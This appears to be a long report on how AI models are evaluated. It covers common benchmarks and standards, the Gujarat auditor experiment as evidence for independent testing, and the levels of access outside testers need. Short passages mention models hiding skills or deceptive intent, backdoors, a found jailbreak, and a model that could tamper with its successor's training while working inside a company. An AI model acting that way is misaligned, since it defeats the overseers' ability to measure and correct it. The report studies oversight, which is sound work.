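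The firm had good reasons for the changes and had been planning them for months. Still, a developer that chose its own weights after seeing the results could do the same thing on purpose. In the example above, model A's developer would quote 74 and model B's would cite the stakes weights. Test makers can prevent this by fixing the weights before they see any scores, and by publishing the separate results so that others can try different weights.

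Usage weights are mostly a matter of fact, and developers could supply them by publishing totals for each kind of request without revealing individual conversations. But statisticians can't work out stakes weights, such as how many bad emails are as serious as one bad diagnosis, so the people who bear the risk should have a say in them. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Patients and doctors, for example, are better placed than a model's developer to say which medical errors matter.

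A buyer can more easily decide what to measure, because it knows its own needs. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions can give coding a weight of zero and draw its test from the questions its patients already ask.

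## Why has no common testing standard prevailed?

A school exam board writes the questions, tells schools how to run the exam, decides what goes on the certificate and sets the pass mark. Several groups have tried to standardise AI testing, but each has settled only some of these things. Some fixed the questions, while others fixed the procedure, what gets reported or the pass mark.

### Common questions

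Researchers at Stanford University made the first large attempt at a common standard in November 2022 with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Developers at the time mostly chose their own benchmarks, and the average model had results for only about 18% of HELM's core tests. The Stanford team ran 30 models on nearly all of these tests under the same conditions and scored them on seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right).

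Stanford's HELM showed that an outside group could test many companies' models in the same way. But nobody had to use it, and developers kept choosing other benchmarks for their launches. Most of its original tests were short questions, which became less useful as models improved, and the Stanford team later built new leaderboards with different tests.

In December 2024 the industry consortium MLCommons launched AILuminate, a test of chatbots' answers in twelve hazard categories, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). Academics, civil society representatives and staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia helped develop it, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The test has 24,000 prompts and a five-point grading scale, according to LatticeFlow AI's *MLCommons / AILuminate*. A set of AI models grades the answers, and MLCommons publishes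 an overall grade for each system and one for each hazard.

AILuminate is the closest thing to a school exam, because it fixes the questions, the graders and the grades. But a good grade means only that a chatbot rarely gives harmful answers to the kinds of request in the test, which is little help in judging a programming agent. MLCommons publishes results for English and French, and is still developing Chinese and Hindi versions. Its jailbreak resistance test is a draft, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a standard for agent reliability among the organisation's current projects.

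### Common procedure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, has concentrated on how to run a test, leaving the choice of questions to the tester. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, with comments open until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three stages: choosing benchmarks that suit the objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

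A related publication, AI 800-3, came out in February and deals with statistics. In NIST's *New Report*, the agency separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind. The estimates are usually similar, but the margins of error aren't. In a simple case, the variance of generalised accuracy is

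σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk)

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of runs per question, σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same question. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term counts, because the questions are fixed. Suppose a model averages 80% over five runs of 198 questions, with σ_b² at 0.12 and σ_w² at 0.04. Its benchmark accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and its generalised accuracy a margin of about 5 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on questions of that kind.

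NIST also demonstrates generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A basic version is log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b, where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is ability and b is difficulty. An AI model with θ = 1.4 has an 80% chance on an average question (b = 0) and a 60% chance on a harder one (b = 1). NIST applied the method to 22 AI models and found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for them. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty. Testers can use such estimates to spot faulty questions, but the method requires more assumptions than a plain average.

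Other countries have built on NIST's work. In July, the AI Security Institute announced in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, had completed its first guidance. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party testers and refers them to the January draft of AI 800-2, so NIST had apparently not finalised it by then.

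The network's main contribution is a compromise on how much to standardise. Under this compromise, testers should always mark every model's answers with the same criteria and graders, but they may vary the prompts and settings to find out the best each model can do. The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out red teaming, uplift studies and tests of tendency, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

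### Common reports

A standard can also let testers use any method as long as they describe it properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what developers should publish about benchmarks of chemical and biological risk. A developer should state, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active and how well human experts did.

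Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied these criteria in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers marked the report separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each met, in part or in full, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

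Most individual tests met far fewer than 16 criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 at least partly, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI's tests ranged from one on laboratory protocols that met 11 of 20 criteria to a set of long questions about biological risk that met 8 of 22.

Some of the gaps hid important information. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. A reader of Google DeepMind's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it was around expert level.

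Reed and colleagues marked the reports against a checklist that they had helped write and that didn't exist when the companies published them. They picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and three reports from 2025 can't show what developers publish now.

### A common pass mark

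China has gone furthest in setting a common testing standard. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and was translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard lists 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, breaches of privacy and badly inaccurate answers in medical services.

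Each provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, which cover discrimination and violations of "socialist core values", and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.

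Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and no more than 5% of those in the other, so providers can't make a model look safe by having it refuse everything.

One provider's pass mark of 95% can't be compared with another's 92%, because each wrote its own questions. An average score can also hide serious failures. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model could fail all 50 on each of three of the most heavily tested risks, answer the rest safely and still score about 92.5%.

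The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, but companies can't easily ignore it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a 2025 study, explains that providers whose services could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) lists GB/T 45654 among the requirements that providers must satisfy. CSET is less sure that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete intensely and release new models quickly. The output tests measure harmful content and refusals, so a model could pass them and still be highly capable of breaking into computer systems, for example.

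### International and European standards bodies

The main international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An auditor can use it to certify how a company manages its AI work, but it doesn't set a test for the models. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards to support the AI Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management. The Commission's request concerned high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, more than general-purpose models.

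The International Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid (the results hold in real conditions) and reproducible. Any good test has these qualities, so the developer can still choose the questions and the method. Neither international nor European bodies have produced a common set of questions or a pass mark for general-purpose models.

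### Why none of these has become the norm

Models outgrow testing standards much faster than the standards can be written. China's standards committee published the technical document behind GB/T 45654 in February 2024, and the standard took effect 21 months later. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within about five months of making it. New kinds of testing also need new standards. China is already developing a mandatory standard for AI agents, according to *Boiling the Frog*. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a consultation on uplift studies only on November 24, with comments due by February 22.

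Developers also have reasons to avoid a common test. Only one can come first, so the rest would rather quote a benchmark that suits them better. They have considerable freedom to choose what they report. Meta, for example, made 27 private entries on Chatbot Arena, and OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score or a small increase makes the developer look good. The o3 report included a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer from several, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version that required the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure. OpenAI may not have meant to hide the improvement, since SecureBio published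 its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the risk hadn't changed.

Testers can't openly share questions about how to make a weapon. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and the public couldn't tell whether they required planning or only recall. With so few questions, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Publishing one example with the sensitive details removed would help readers judge the test, but other testers still couldn't run it.

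Governments can build secret tests, though slowly. Scale AI and CAISI announced a partnership in February 2025 and released their first benchmark, DualChem, 20 months later. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale withheld the data so that no model could have trained on it, so testers elsewhere have to trust that Scale and the US government wrote good questions.

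Cost is another obstacle. Grading one model on GDPval's public tasks took experts roughly 2,000 hours, which would cost $100,000 at $50 an hour. The Stanford team spent about $38,000 on API fees alone for HELM in 2022, when models produced much shorter answers. The International Network expects many third-party testers to be short of resources, and considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. If a standard required expensive tests, only developers and governments could afford to follow it.

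Even a good and affordable standard would need someone to impose it, and no organisation has authority over every tester.

| Attempt | Written by | What it fixes | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford researchers | Questions, prompts and scoring | Nobody |
| AILuminate | An industry consortium | Prompts, graders and grades | Nobody |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | The US government | Procedure and reporting | Nobody |
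| STREAM | Researchers | The contents of a report | Nobody |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Chinese authorities, with companies such as Baidu and DeepSeek | Pass marks, and the size and coverage of the question banks | Providers of public services in China |

Governments also disagree about what a safe answer is. A chatbot that argued for replacing China's political system would risk failing the Chinese test, but few other governments would object. China also doesn't belong to the International Network. Governments don't always publish their methods, so other testers can't adopt them. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework without releasing the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

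### The case against an early standard

A common standard could also do harm if it came too soon. Suppose that in 2025 a government had required every programming model to score at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later found faulty tests and leaked solutions in the benchmark, so a model that had memorised the answers might have passed while one that was better at programming failed. OpenAI could drop the benchmark with a blog post, but a government would have had to change its rules.

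A compulsory test also gives developers a stronger reason to train for it. The Chinese standard suggests collecting questions that provoke risky answers, using them to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but if the same questions appear in the official assessment, the model will look safer than it is. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

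Another risk is that the earliest standards will cover whatever is easiest to score. The International Network warns that automated grading can push testers towards qualities that a machine can mark and away from those they care about. Its first guidance is on automated tests, because new testers will probably start with those. If funders and regulators treat that guidance as the definition of good testing, they may neglect harder work such as trials with real users.

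Waiting also has drawbacks. Developers trained models on SWE-bench Verified's material, deliberately or not, even though no law required anyone to use the benchmark. Its popularity also helped to expose its faults, since a widely quoted test attracts more scrutiny than one a single company runs in private. The argument against early standards is therefore convincing for fixed public questions and legally binding scores, but much weaker for reporting. Developers can't train a model to do better on a rule that requires them to publish the number of runs or an example question, and a poor reporting rule is fairly easy to correct. McCaslin and colleagues expect STREAM to need updates as the science matures.

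### Fixed rules and changing questions

One compromise is to standardise the procedure and the report but replace the questions regularly. NIST has started something similar. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the agency would grade models on exclusive data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with models that handle both images and text, and will withhold the test data from the models until they are tested.

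For a general-purpose model, testers could publish in advance how they define the skill, choose questions and mark answers. They would then write new questions for each round and mark every model the same way. Where elicitation details are too sensitive or commercially valuable to publish, Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer share them with an independent third party, which could publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

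Scores from different rounds would still be hard to compare. In the formula above, a model's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the question's difficulty. If every model's θ and every question's b rose by 0.5, the scores would be the same. So a tester who changes all the questions and all the models at once can't tell whether the models have improved or the test has become easier. To compare rounds, the tester has to keep some questions or older models from one round to the next.

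A tester can also follow the procedure perfectly and still use a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. Good reporting makes that easier to notice, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most favourable test and describing it in full. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the test, or at least be able to run a different one.

A shared testing procedure cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Two testers could agree that o3 scores 44% on the harder virology test and still disagree about whether the model needs extra safeguards. The answer depends on how much a model with that score would help a real attacker, how well the safeguards work and how much risk the public will accept. Laws that direct developers to follow recognised standards don't resolve this, because nobody has yet agreed on a standard for general-purpose models.

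## What do independent testers add?

Without an agreed standard, a developer can choose the tests for its own model, run them and decide which results to publish. It also benefits from good results, because high scores attract customers and reassuring safety tests help it release the model on time. Outsiders can't easily check the results, since much of the evidence is inside the company, including internal test logs, training records and versions of the model without safeguards. Some of this evidence is too dangerous to publish. People who rely on the results therefore need a checker who can see the evidence and doesn't gain from a particular answer.

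Many industries already have independent testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* points out that drug companies can't certify their own medicines as safe, and argues that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests by developers or by testers they picked. This is an exaggeration, because anyone can test a public model and two governments test frontier models before release. But developers largely control deeper access to their models.

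Supporters of outside testing expect it to make results less biased, bring in wider expertise, replicate developers' findings and increase public trust. The best evidence is about bias and comes from pollution control in India.

### The experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

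Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that they judged subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was probably less than the measurements cost, so some auditors may never have taken them. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.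 These repeats are called back-checks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. A suspiciously high 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

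Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. After the researchers adjusted for the missing audits, the reduction was still 19 points.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new system, where their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant. So the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

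Pollution also fell, though the evidence is weaker. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

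Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. When a plant exceeded the limit by more than ten times, the regulator threatened to close it or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

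Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They tested it as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped by itself. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

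The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that almost anything would have been better than the old system, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. The researchers' account partly supports this, since regulators, auditors and plants all told them before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. AI testers are probably less biased than Gujarat's auditors were, because a group that publishes under its own name has more of a reputation to lose than an auditor selling reports for less than the measurements cost. But AI testers' results are harder to verify, because they often disagree about what to measure, whereas a back-check repeats a measurement of the same chimney and compares it with a fixed limit.

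Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees for auditors in 2015, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that it still hadn't introduced on-site back-checks four years later. India's national rules of 2025 provide for random allocation of auditors, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*. The rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't address the conflict of interest that payment can create, according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025).

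### Auditors who depend on their clients

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. According to Brundage and colleagues, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit could have cost Andersen both fees, and its auditors were partly checking arrangements its consultants had helped design. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act later restricted such consulting, but companies still hire and pay their auditors.

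A famous failure can't show how common the problem is. Comparisons are more informative, and Duflo and colleagues cite one between two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company does most of the checking itself. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

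Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI testers. Epoch AI's GPQA results mostly matched the developers' own, so developers don't seem to make up their benchmark scores. Developers have more room for bias in choosing what to test and what to publish. For example, an outsider who only reran Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reproduced its figures and still missed the comparison with human experts. To reduce this kind of bias, testers must be able to choose their own questions.

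### Wider expertise

Outsiders may also know things that a developer's staff don't. A company that is good at training language models may have few people who understand power grids or laboratory work. Brundage and colleagues also warn that close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. A tester who works with several developers can recognise a weakness in one company's model after seeing it in another's.

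Outsiders have found real problems in AI systems. The British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, and UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. In October 2026, METR's reviewers, who had deep access, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring.

These examples show that outside testing can work, but not how often it does. Developers and testers can choose which successes to publicise, and system cards often give few details of outside tests or leave out the testers' names. It's also hard to know whether a developer's own staff would have found the same problems soon afterwards.

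The available expertise is still narrow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated organisations employed only a few hundred people to test frontier models for safety. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinates private testers, were in the United States or Britain. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's social effects. Testers who have much the same training as the developer's staff and come from the same few cities may well overlook the same risks.

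### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in hacking ability, and restricted it to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The announcement was both a warning and good advertising for the model. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that Anthropic's test conditions weren't clear.

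Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim in June using public evidence. It treated finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them as separate skills, because an attacker needs both and a model may improve at only one.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

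Epoch AI found that people who considered the two models about equally good were relying partly on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturated, which hid the difference between the models. Epoch AI had to correct for faults in the benchmarks too. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 software flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60% to 70% were exploitable in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated a score of 65% as full marks.

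The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 major organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262% more. Mythos Preview may not account for all of the increase, because Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free usage, so they were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, widely used software that people had already searched with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was uncertain and probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

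Epoch AI didn't need Anthropic's permission or access to the restricted model to produce a useful review. The review separated a well-supported claim from a doubtful one and explained why people had disagreed. But it wasn't a full replication, because many of the scores came from developers' own publications. For one of Anthropic's benchmarks, Epoch AI gave Mythos Preview 100% because Anthropic had written that the model exploited every flaw tested. If the developers had measured badly, the index would have included their errors.

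Only a tester with access to the model could fill that gap. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Outside testing had confirmed that the model was an advance, but it hadn't established how much damage the model could do.

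### Does outside testing earn public trust?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists public trust among the benefits of third-party evaluation, along with checking developers' claims and helping customers choose products. But outside evaluators don't always earn trust. The Indian state of Gujarat had required outside audits for over a decade, but its regulator considered them so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the requirement removed, complaining that the regulator didn't follow up on the reports.

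Testers can earn trust over time. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Companies can pay for such marks voluntarily because buyers avoid products without them. But testers of consumer products have had decades to develop their methods and show that their marks are reliable, while AI testers still disagree about which methods to use.

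Careful companies also have a reason to want their competitors tested. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula containing the toxic chemical melamine, and thousands of babies went to hospital. Brundage and colleagues report that people distrusted Chinese milk products in general for at least a decade. A serious accident with one company's AI model could likewise make people distrust other companies' models.

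These analogies are much weaker evidence about trust than the Gujarat experiment is about bias. Trust is also worth having only if the product deserves it. Enron's investors, for example, trusted its false accounts partly because Arthur Andersen had approved them.

### Don't developers know their models best?

A developer's staff have worked with a model for months, can look inside it, and know which weaknesses appeared during training. An outsider may misread a result that the staff would understand immediately. Outside testing can also create new risks. Anthropic's hacking incidents in 2026, for example, all began with an outside supplier's exercises.

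Internal testers know their systems well, which is a good reason to keep internal testing, but not to rely on it alone. The Boeing employees also knew their aircraft well, and some still felt unable to say what was wrong with it. In computer security, companies hire outsiders to break into their systems, and these outsiders sometimes find serious flaws that excellent internal teams have missed. They work best with the internal team's help, because they don't have to spend the first week working out how the system fits together.

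### Do outsiders have enough time?

According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks with a model and often had only days. By comparison, certifying an aircraft takes months. Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI is a recent exception to these short testing periods. Testers also lost time to limits on how many requests they could send and to faults that appeared only after hours of testing. Sometimes a developer updated the model partway through, which made the earlier results useless.

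A short test can find a real flaw, but a clean result from one is much less informative. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the test is thorough enough to find the flaw 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if the test is rushed and would find it 30% of the time. Testers should therefore report how long they had and what they didn't try.

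### Can a clean report do harm?

A clean report is dangerous if people believe it means more than it does. Financial auditors have struggled with this for decades. They promise only reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are correct, but the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud. Audit inspectors have also repeatedly criticised auditors for following procedures without looking for deeper problems.

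Gujarat's figures show that a passing report can be weak evidence of compliance. Under the old system, 56% of back-check readings were within the legal limit, but auditors reported about 85% of readings as within it. If auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there, about a third of the passing readings were false, so a passing reading raised the chance that a plant was within the limit only from 56% to 66%. Under the new system, a passing reading was correct about 92% of the time.

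A test report on an AI product can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their products. A reader may not realise that the testers examined an earlier version, or only one kind of risk.

A report may also help the company more than the public. One advantage of audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that a favourable one could help a responsible company defend itself in court. But a weak audit could protect a careless company in the same way, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

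The danger of false reassurance is a strong argument against weak tests and vague reports. But a developer's own report that finds no problems can mislead people in the same ways, and the developer has more reason to let that happen, so the danger isn't a good reason to leave testing to developers.

### When outside testing is decoration

Testing by a third party isn't enough if the developer controls the test and can hire a different tester next time. If a developer hires a tester for three days, supplies the questions and approves the wording of the report before publication, the public will learn little more than it would have from the developer, even if the tester is honest. The value of independent testing therefore depends heavily on how much access testers have and who pays them.

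The scope of a test matters as much as the tester's independence. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An AI developer could similarly arrange a rigorous outside test of a minor risk and have its own staff test for the main one.

Even an accurate and wide-ranging report achieves little if nobody acts on it. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the pollution limit had little to fear from honest auditors, and they don't seem to have cut their pollution. An AI developer can respond to a bad result by fixing the problem, delaying the release or doing nothing. If it tells the tester in advance which results would delay a release, outsiders can later check whether it kept its word.

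Some outside testing is worthwhile without any of these arrangements. Epoch AI's review of Mythos had no formal consequences, but it helped companies judge how urgently they needed to patch their software. Independent benchmark scores can also help customers choose between two models, and customers can act on them without waiting for the developer. Outside testing is most likely to have no practical effect when only the developer can act on the results and it has already decided to release the model.

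## What access and independence do outside testers need?

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon. A tester with an ordinary account asks for help, and the model refuses. The refusal shows the safeguards worked, but the tester needs a version of the model without them to check the claim. If the developer also claims to have removed dangerous material from the training data, the tester needs to see the data, or at least the records of how staff filtered it.

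A tester with all of this can still write a lenient report if the developer chose the tester, pays it and can end its work at any time. Access determines what testers can find out, but how hard they look and what they publish also depend on their independence.

### From a public account to the developer's files

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make it more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before.

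| Access | What testers get | What their results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public account | The released product, with its filters and usage limits | How the product treats ordinary users |
| AL1 | The model before release, versions without safety training, its raw reasoning, and switches for the filters | The model can do at least this much, and has no obvious dangerous abilities beyond it |
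| AL2 | Token probabilities, further training on the testers' own data, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A closer estimate of the most the model can do, and of how well the safeguards hold |
| AL3 | The model's internal workings, full internal test reports, and details of the training data | Whether the model hides abilities, and whether the developer reported its own results correctly |

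With AL1, or "black-box" access, testers can prompt the model but can't look inside it. Reading its raw reasoning helps them tell a model that can't do a task from one that decided not to. But they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they may miss problems that only unusual prompts reveal.

AL2 adds "grey-box" access, which includes the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a dangerous answer is four tokens long, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.1 given the tokens before it. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who can see the probabilities can calculate this directly. Without them, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. The calculation covers only that exact wording, so the total chance of a dangerous answer could be higher.

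Testers at AL2 can also train the model further on their own examples. If a model has learned to refuse a task or hide a skill, a little training may bring the skill back. This matters most for models that customers can retrain.

"White-box" access, at AL3, adds the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, and gradients show how small changes inside the model would change its output. Testers can look for internal signs of deception, or alter the activations to see whether a hidden ability appears. The evidence that this works comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried it on a closed model.

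The code mentions three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues think their levels match these, though they acknowledge others could read the code differently. They think developers can clearly achieve AL2. But even AL1 provided for more time than testers were getting. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed.

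Developers can partly make up for limiting one kind of access by giving testers more of another. For example, testers who have little time can get precise results from fewer runs if they can see the model's token probabilities. But testers who can only query the model may never find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even if they can read all the training data.

The developer's records matter most for claims about the company itself. The least a developer can disclose is a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust that statement, whereas full internal reports would have let METR check it.

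Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model could do harm while working inside the company, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk then depends largely on whether the company's monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to warnings. Outside testers couldn't learn either of these things from the released model, even with unlimited access to it.

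### What the assurance levels mean

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) that describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions, rather than what access testers receive. The more an auditor has to take on trust from the company, the lower the level.

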